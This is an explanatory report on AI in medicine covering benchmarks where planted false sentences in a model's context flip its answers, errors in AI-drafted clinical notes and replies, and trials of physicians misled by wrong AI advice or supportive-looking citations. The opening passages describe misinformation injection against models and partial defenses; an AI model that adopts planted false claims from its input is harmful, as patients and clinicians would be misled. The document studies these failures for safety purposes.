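A developer could warn a model that the added context might be false, outdated or irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues tested such a warning on 600 questions. The attack success rate fell by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested, to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. A warning is easy to add, so it is worth including, but it does not identify which sentence is false.

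Letting the model search the web helped more in a small test, cutting the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest questions from 81.5% to 16.1%. Each rate is based on only about 30 questions, because the model got most of the hardest ones wrong even without a false sentence. Flash-Lite had the same search tool, but false sentences still turned 40.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so access to evidence helps only if the model can use it to reject the false claim.

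Most of the models in these experiments are old. Chen and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. MPIB covers only open models, including the Qwen-2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families, which all have successors. MedMisBench has the most recent commercial models in these experiments, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they came out in February and March 2026 and their developers have since released newer ones. The percentages should therefore not be applied to current products.

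Results for one newer open model suggest some improvement, though false statements still often misled it. Sakib and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on MedMisBench's expert-level questions, where a single false sentence changed 36.7% of its initially correct answers to the option that the sentence supported. Zhou and colleagues had reported 49.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. On MPIB, 28.9% of the newer model's answers to planted text in documents were rated as moderate harm or worse, compared with 53.1% to 60.9% for the three Qwen-2.5 models. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Sakib and colleagues used a different rating model for MPIB and may have run MedMisBench differently from Zhou and colleagues.

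## Errors in notes and messages that AI drafts for clinicians

Language models also make mistakes when nobody has planted false text in their input. Clinics now use them for routine writing. An **ambient scribe** listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Other tools draft discharge summaries from hospital records, or replies to messages patients send through online portals. A clinician is responsible for checking each draft before signing or sending it, so the errors that reach a patient depend on both the software and the clinician's review.

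### How software drafts a note

An AI scribe records the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A language model then selects what is clinically relevant and arranges it as a note. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, which becomes part of the patient's record. For a discharge summary or a reply to a patient, the model works from the record or the patient's message instead of a recording, along with any errors they already contain.

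Some errors come from faulty speech recognition. At a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the AI scribe transcribed pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, as "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun. A physician will catch these errors because they are absurd, but a mistake that produces the name of another real drug is harder to catch. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a note in which cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, had replaced Cetraben, a skin cream.

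A transcript can also accurately record a conversation that already contained errors. Rabotin (2026) reports that in simulated visits in English and Spanish, AI scribes carried the interpreter's errors into the notes.

Even with a perfect transcript, the model still has to do the hardest step, which is deciding what to leave out and turning a tentative conversation into definite statements. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found many errors of this kind. One clinician said that reception would arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but the note recorded it as done that day. Another offered a choice of two antibiotics, but the note listed both as prescribed.

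Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said they could not examine the patient as they normally would, but the note still described the patient's rash under physical examination. In a SOAP note, this moves a claim from the subjective section to the objective section, and a later reader will assume that a clinician saw the rash.

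### Errors per sentence and errors per note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI-written notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Each experiment produced 25 notes, mostly from mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged that the notes had omitted relevant information from 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences.

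These percentages sound small, but a note has many sentences and a conversation has more. The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences and the transcripts 49,590, which gives these averages:

- A note had about 29 sentences, and 1.47% of 29 is 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note.
- A consultation had about 110 sentences, and 3.45% of 110 is 3.8 omitted sentences per note.

The doctors classified an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues stress that a larger share of hallucinations were major (44%, against 16.7% of omissions). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. On average, there was one major hallucination for every five notes and about two major omissions for every three.

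The averages do not show how many notes contained an error. If each sentence had the same independent chance of being hallucinated, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, in which case the share would be lower.

The averages also don't describe any one product. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts before writing, and its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. Another experiment used notes written by clinicians. The best two prompts did much better. One produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor, and the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The figures are therefore more useful for seeing how errors add up than for judging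 scribes on sale today.

### Scribes in routine use

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real visits at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had included or attributed wrongly in 9.3%. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed.

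Two-thirds of the drafts had no errors, and most errors were mild. But 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had such an error. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot. They rated the drafts of their own visits from memory, so these figures would leave out any error in a detail the physician had forgotten.

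Fox and colleagues tested newer AI scribes, using notes generated in June and August 2026. At least one error serious enough to count remained after their checks in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to patient records, which might supply a name or date in a clinic. The figure was 24.8% when invented identities and dates were excluded.

Language models did most of the reviewing in this study, which is unusual. One model proposed thousands of possible errors, then the same model and a second one tried to refute each candidate that seemed important. Clinicians then checked small samples. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors the models had confirmed, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. However, the two clinicians also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed into those samples. Either the models were rejecting real errors or clinicians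 tend to agree when shown a possible error, and the test does not show which explanation is right.

The measured error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of candidate errors that the reviewing model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. This helps explain the wide range of published hallucination rates for medical summaries, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives as 1.47% to 61.6%. A hospital can't compare two vendors' error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to both.

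### Comparison with human notes

Clinicians' own notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. The model's notes in their study look slightly better, with 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, but different reviewers produced the two sets of figures. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes in their own experiment, those notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

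Studies are more informative when the same people judge both kinds of document. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, where 22 physicians reviewed the summaries without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a similar comparison of 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's comparison of scribe notes with physicians' notes for the same visits.

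| Comparison | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco discharge summaries | Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| San Francisco discharge summaries | Potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Dutch discharge summaries | Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Vendor's study of scribe notes | Notes with a hallucination | 31% | 20% |

The human versions did better on every measure in the table, though the absolute risk in San Francisco was low. Only one AI summary, and none by a physician, received an overall score in the range for possible permanent harm. The San Francisco reviewers showed no significant preference for either version and rated their overall quality about the same, even though the AI summaries had 60% more errors. They found the AI summaries more concise and coherent. A more readable summary can evidently make as good an overall impression despite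 having more errors.

Readers may not be able to tell which documents to treat with more suspicion. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) asked four physicians to sort 60 Swiss discharge notes into human-written and AI-written. The physicians were right 51.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

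The results for AI scribes are less favorable. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* describes a US Veterans Health Administration study that compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, based on recordings of standardized visits. The scribes' notes were consistently worse. The researchers recommended using scribes only for drafts that a clinician reviews and edits. Clinicians in such a study may write more careful notes than they would at the end of a full day, when a scribe would be most useful.

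### Time saved and burnout

AI scribes can reduce the time physicians spend on notes. The randomized trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* compared physicians given one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, with a control group. Those with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those with DAX showed no significant change. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits could be larger.

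The trial's measures of well-being improved more consistently. Scores on a 10-to-50-point questionnaire about working conditions rose by nearly 3 points with either product compared with the control group. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have affected their answers. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

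According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, a study across several health systems also found modest time savings, but no significant difference in the time clinicians spent on records outside working hours. Savings this small leave physicians little time to check a draft carefully against the conversation, and a check that took as long as writing the note would cancel them.

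### What clinicians do with the drafts

Most physicians in the Davis pilot changed little. Among the 960 notes with editing data, the median share of words changed was 9%, and 14.9% of the notes went into the record with no edits. Such light editing may have been reasonable, since most of the rated drafts had no errors to correct. But physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, which is hard to explain by the software alone. Differences in specialty or preferred style may explain some of the gap, and differences in how closely physicians read probably explain some of it too. Taylor and colleagues did not report whether physicians left any of the notes with serious errors unedited.

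Clinicians seem much less willing to use drafted replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had more text to review. Clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used in the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, and measured time savings were inconsistent.

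Low use of AI drafts gives some protection, because an unused draft can't mislead a patient. Frequent editing is weaker evidence of safety. The drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies, and a physician can shorten one and soften its tone without noticing that a dose is wrong.

Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with what physicians wrote in 146,000 portal conversations. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and skipped follow-up questions. The missing questions could matter most. If the dizzy woman in the invented case had written to her physician, a draft might have explained how to stand up slowly and when to measure her blood pressure. Even if all of that were correct, the physician would still need to notice that nobody had asked her about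 bleeding.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

A physician can check a note for hallucinations one sentence at a time, but checking for omissions requires remembering what was said in the conversation and noticing what the note leaves out. In Asgari and colleagues' material, this means checking about 29 written sentences for hallucinations and recalling about 110 spoken ones for omissions, often after seeing other patients.

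A good note leaves out most of the conversation, so a gap is also not suspicious in itself. Asgari and colleagues judged only 3.45% of the transcript sentences to be wrongly omitted, and many others were left out for good reason. Readers can't tell from a fluent note alone whether an omission was justified.

Physicians can find omissions when asked to look for them. In the Davis pilot, they reported more omissions than hallucinations, but the survey directly asked whether the draft had left out something they would have included. A physician who reads a draft before signing it may not check for omissions.

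Language models have a similar weakness when they check notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' paper, concludes that models are better at verifying what a note contains than at finding what it lacks. Its remedy is to list the facts the note should contain and have the model check for each one. "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" is much easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" The method still misses some omissions when related information appears elsewhere in the note. A clinic could give physicians a similar list, but a person or a model would first have to identify the important facts.

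### How a signed error reaches later notes

Fox and colleagues found that in a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording. The AI scribe's note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, a standard early treatment for a heart attack.

If the physician signs this note, a nurse may add the allergy to the patient's allergy list, and the next physician may copy it into a new note, as clinicians often do with a patient's history. Software that summarizes the record will then find the allergy in several places. All of these entries come from one inaudible answer, but they look like independent confirmations. As with the false dose in the Doctronic note, later readers would not see where the claim came from, but here nobody tried to deceive the software.

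Correcting the record is also harder than adding to it. A physician who doubts the allergy can ask the patient, but a patient having a heart attack may be unable to answer. Physicians are reluctant to delete an allergy because giving a drug to someone who is allergic to it can be fatal. In this case, that caution would mean withholding a treatment the patient needs.

If the first note leaves out a real allergy, later notes based on it will leave it out too, until somebody asks the patient again. Keeping the recording or transcript would let a clinician recover the missing fact, but only if they had a reason to look. It would help more with false statements, particularly if the software linked each statement in the note to the words that support it. The aspirin allergy, for example, would have had nothing to link to. The scribe studies described here assessed individual notes without following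 errors into later ones, so they do not show how often errors carried from one note to the next harm patients.

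## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Hospitals rely on physicians to correct AI scribes' drafts, and Doctronic relies on them to review its prescriptions. Researchers have tested this safeguard by giving physicians advice that contains known errors and measuring how much worse they do.

### A trial with deliberate errors

The most direct test took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so these physicians should have been harder to mislead than most.

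Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

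Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
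| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the gaps between the averages because they come from a statistical model. The intervals are wide because the trial was small, but even 8.3 points would be a substantial loss.

Both groups had taken the same course and diagnosed the same vignettes with access to the same model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the inserted errors. It does not measure the effect of using AI, because no group worked without it.

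The missing group also makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the control group had unaltered advice on all six vignettes. A physician who spotted an error in the altered advice had to solve that case without help, and might have scored lower even without trusting the AI too much. Some of the 14-point difference is probably due to this lost help, but the trial can't show how much.

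The average understates the loss on the altered vignettes. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points. It was probably larger among the physicians who read the advice.

The trial also can't show whether the AI course helped, because every participant had taken it. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect.

### What vignettes leave out

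The patients in the trial were fictitious. In a clinic, a physician might discover that the advice was wrong by asking another question, repeating the examination, ordering a test, or seeing the patient again if the treatment fails. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies in this field have used static text or structured tasks, not live consultations.

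Half of the recommendations in the treatment group contained a serious error, so the 14-point loss is not a good estimate of the effect of ordinary ChatGPT use. But the high error rate may have made some physicians less trusting than usual.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

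| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures apply to one image-reading task, and 12 errors in 40 is again a high rate.

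### Pathologists who changed a correct answer

Neither experiment compared the same person's decisions about the same case with and without advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 28 pathology experts, though it used an image-analysis program, not a language model. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the program's estimates in view. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

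The program made the experts more accurate on average, but in about 7% of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert gave up a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Suppose the true figure is 40% and the program gives 70%. An expert with enough time might move from 40% to 50%, while a hurried one might move to 60%. Each counts as one reversal, but the hurried expert's error is twice as large.

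Psychologists measure this kind of movement with the **weight of advice**:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In the example, the unhurried expert's weight is 10/30, or 0.33, and the hurried expert's is 20/30, or 0.67. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

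Giving advice about half the weight is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either alone. This habit can improve an expert's accuracy on average but still pull them away from a correct answer when the program is wrong. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the program less.

The 14 points and the 7% measure different things, so they don't show that language models mislead physicians twice as much as image software does. The 14 points is the difference between two groups' average scores, which included partial credit, in a trial where half the recommendations given to one group were wrong. The 7% is the share of assessments in which a correct answer became wrong. It depends on how often the program erred and how often the experts were initially right, and it doesn't count cases where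 an expert was wrong both times.

Neither number is the probability that a physician will follow a wrong recommendation. Estimating that from the pathology data would require counting only the images where the expert's first answer was correct and the program was wrong. No group repeated the task without advice, so some experts might have changed their answers because of the second look rather than the advice.

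### How often the advice itself could cause harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure how often a model's own advice is dangerous, which experiments with selected or inserted errors can't show. They took 100 cases across ten specialties from real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.

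The researchers listed actions that a physician might take in each case, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale for its benefit and potential harm. For example, a good plan for a simple urinary infection would include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while an opioid for the pain would count as harmful. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

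The current version of the study focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, which is a problem for a safeguard that depends on a reader noticing them.

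These figures describe potential harm if a physician followed the advice as a complete plan, but no patient received the advice. Wu and colleagues also say their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also assessed doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice. So a patient who can't see a specialist for months might be better off with a physician who consults even a mediocre model, if the alternative really is no action. Usually the alternative is the physician's own judgment, which they also tested.

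### Physicians who ignored good advice

Wu and colleagues asked 101 board-certified US physicians to write plans for six of the cases each. The physicians handled, in random order, two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who did not, but this comparison is weaker because physicians chose whether to use it.

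The assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. They exchanged messages with GPT-5.4 only 1.8 times per case on average, and often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the suggestions alone.

This is the opposite of the problem in Pakistan, where physicians accepted advice too readily. Adding every suggestion from GPT-5.4 would have worked here because most of them were good. A physician who did the same with the altered ChatGPT recommendations would have copied an error into half of the cases. Physicians need to tell good advice from bad, which they can't do just by trusting AI more or less.

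The scoring may favor AI somewhat because complete plans score higher. Many of the missing items were counseling or follow-up, which a busy physician may see no need to write down.

### Other trials in which AI helped

Earlier results were less encouraging. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

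Newer trials have found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but again, clinicians using AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

In a much larger experiment, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,250 treatment plans for complex lung cancer from 250 physicians at 98 Chinese institutions (*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*). The physicians worked unaided, with retrieved reference material, or with an AI system that used the same material. A panel of 20 senior physicians had set the requirements for a good plan in each case without seeing the AI's output.

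Average scores out of 100 were 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with references and 66.3 with the AI system. More than half of the 12.9-point gain could therefore have come from better access to references. The AI added another 5.2 points. The scores measure how fully a plan met the panel's requirements, not patient outcomes. Some of the researchers worked for the company that developed the system.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier identified which patients had used the chatbot from the physicians' notes with little better than chance accuracy, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

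The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a classifier that detects overall patterns could miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a serious error. The finding also suggests that the chatbot had little effect on the decisions, good or bad.

### How average benefit and harm can both be real

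AI advice can improve decisions on average while making some of them much worse. The overall effect depends on how often the advice is correct, how much correct advice helps, and how much wrong advice hurts.

In one of the two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-analysis model made a prediction for each photograph and was right on 10 of every 12. Some participants also read an explanation of the prediction written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. In that group, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1.

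The average effect is therefore a gain of about 7.7 points (10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1), which matches the gain that Xu and colleagues report. If the two effects stayed the same, the advice would have to be right about 61% of the time for the average effect to be zero. If it were right only half the time, as in the treatment group in Pakistan, participants would have lost nearly 4 points on average.

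These figures come from laypeople and should not be applied to physicians. But the calculation explains why a trial with a mostly accurate model can find a benefit while a trial with inserted errors finds harm. A more accurate model gives fewer people wrong advice, but each of them may be harmed just as much, or more if they have stopped checking the model's advice.

Xu and colleagues' second experiment seems to show that physicians are less vulnerable. They asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. The researchers conclude that expertise protected the physicians, and medical students given the same task did rely on the AI more.

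However, the physicians named the correct condition first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong advice could not have reduced their average accuracy by much even if they had followed it every time. The Pakistani physicians' accuracy could have fallen much further, so their result is a better guide to what can happen on cases that physicians would normally get right.

### Forming an opinion first

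One possible remedy is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to decide before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Everyone then decided again, with the suggestion shown to those who had first decided alone and hidden from those who had already seen it.

The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Among physicians who read explanations from the language model, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points when the advice was shown first. But physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

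This is weaker support than it seems, because physicians were only 11.5% accurate without the AI and each saw only two or three images with wrong AI predictions. Most would probably have missed all of those images even if they had ignored the AI, and would then have been counted as deferential. The pathology experts had also formed their own opinions first, though two weeks earlier, and some still abandoned correct ones.

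Having physicians decide before they see the model's advice is still worth trying, because it takes little effort and leaves a record of what they first thought. It is harder to do with an AI-drafted note, since the draft is meant to save them from starting without help.

### Warnings and confidence displays

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a remedy, with a design similar to that of the Pakistani trial. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI each evaluated six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

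One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to correct any exaggerated expectations, and a red, yellow or green rating for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best evidence for any of the remedies tested on physicians, although the true benefit could be quite small. The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The traffic light probably mattered more because, unlike a general warning that "AI can make mistakes", it showed physicians which recommendations to check.

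The remedy also depends on the three models detecting the error. They may detect errors that researchers inserted more easily than errors that a model made on its own, because other models may make the same mistake. A shared error would get a green light, which could make the physician more confident in it.

Explanations are a less promising way to help readers judge an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes research in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave AI advice, without necessarily helping them distinguish correct advice from incorrect. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

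### A second model as reviewer

A second model can also correct the advice before a physician reads it. Wu and colleagues tried three arrangements: a model revising its own answer, a second model revising the first one's answer, and a model combining several independent answers. These did not always improve the answers, and gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, which fits the idea that models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

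Review by a second model could be especially useful for omissions, because it can add a test or treatment that the first model left out and a physician might not think of. But Wu and colleagues tested these teams of models without physicians. Better advice should improve decisions on average, though a physician who knows that two models approved an answer may check it less carefully.

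## What citations do to a physician's judgment

Physicians can also check a model's advice against its sources. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said checking references gave them a sense of security. One used the AI search service Perplexity because it shows its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when physicians read the cited text and then decide whether to change their minds.

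### How retrieval works

In **retrieval**, software looks up documents before a language model answers and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then doesn't have to rely only on its training, and it can name the passages it used. Chanda and colleagues built a retrieval system for dermatology called CORA, which works in four steps:

1. Before any question arrives, software divides a textbook and 72 European guidelines into passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
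2. A language model plans a search for the question, and the software finds the 50 passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.
3. The model judges whether these passages are sufficient. If not, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in total.
4. A ranking program selects the ten best passages. A second language model answers from them and lists the ones it used.

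This kind of search is good at finding passages on the right subject, but they may not contain the fact needed to answer the question. The model also generates the list of passages it used, so that list can be wrong too.

Retrieval did improve the models' accuracy on questions from case reports published after their training. With older case reports as the library, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% for Google's small Gemma 3 and from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5. These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient.

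### What 46 physicians did with the answers

The main experiment involved 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages and marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta that a clinic could run on its own computers.

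| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy therefore rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one did worse.

The cause of the improvement is less clear, because everyone got a second look at each question and no group received the passages without CORA's answer. In the Chinese lung cancer experiment, access to references alone produced more than half of the total gain, so the passages may have accounted for much of the improvement here too.

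### Adopting correct advice and resisting wrong advice

Average accuracy combines two kinds of behavior, which Chanda and colleagues measured separately. Each measure counts only the decisions in which following CORA could have made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician adopted CORA's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It was 110/171, or 64.3%.
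- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician kept their own answer, out of those where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It was 31/48, or 64.6%.

Ideally, physicians would always replace a wrong answer with CORA's right one and always keep a right answer when CORA was wrong. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would correct all of their own mistakes when CORA was right, but would also give up every right answer when CORA was wrong. The physicians in the study were more discerning. They gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one 64.3% of the time, but gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong only 35.4% of the time (17 of 48).

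The table shows 23 overturned right answers, six more than these 17. The counts imply that CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer in the other six cases, so wrong advice did not cause those changes. Those physicians may have had second thoughts or clicked the wrong option.

The results look very different when split by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

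| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their correct answer when they saw no support for a wrong one. When they thought a passage supported the wrong answer, they gave up the correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

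Average accuracy barely reflects this problem. If the physicians had resisted wrong advice all 48 times, their final accuracy would have been 84.9% instead of 82.6%. A trial that reported only accuracy could easily miss the problem. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 health care studies in which more than 95% used accuracy as the primary measure. They recommend reporting results separately for cases where the physician and the system disagree, especially where the system is wrong.

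The physicians reasonably took apparent support seriously. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and a majority found support for CORA's answer on about 154 of them. CORA was right on 92.9% of those, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But these percentages also imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers appeared to have support, so a physician who trusted every answer that seemed supported would accept nearly half of the errors.

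### What the split cannot show

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. One group had just 23, so a single physician's choice changes its result by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and 79.2% to 100% without), but they are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A bigger problem is that the physicians themselves judged how well the cited passages supported CORA's answer, after they had seen that answer. Doubt about their own answer might have led some physicians both to read an ambiguous passage generously and to change their minds, in which case the passage itself might have had little effect. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not randomly assign good and bad citations.

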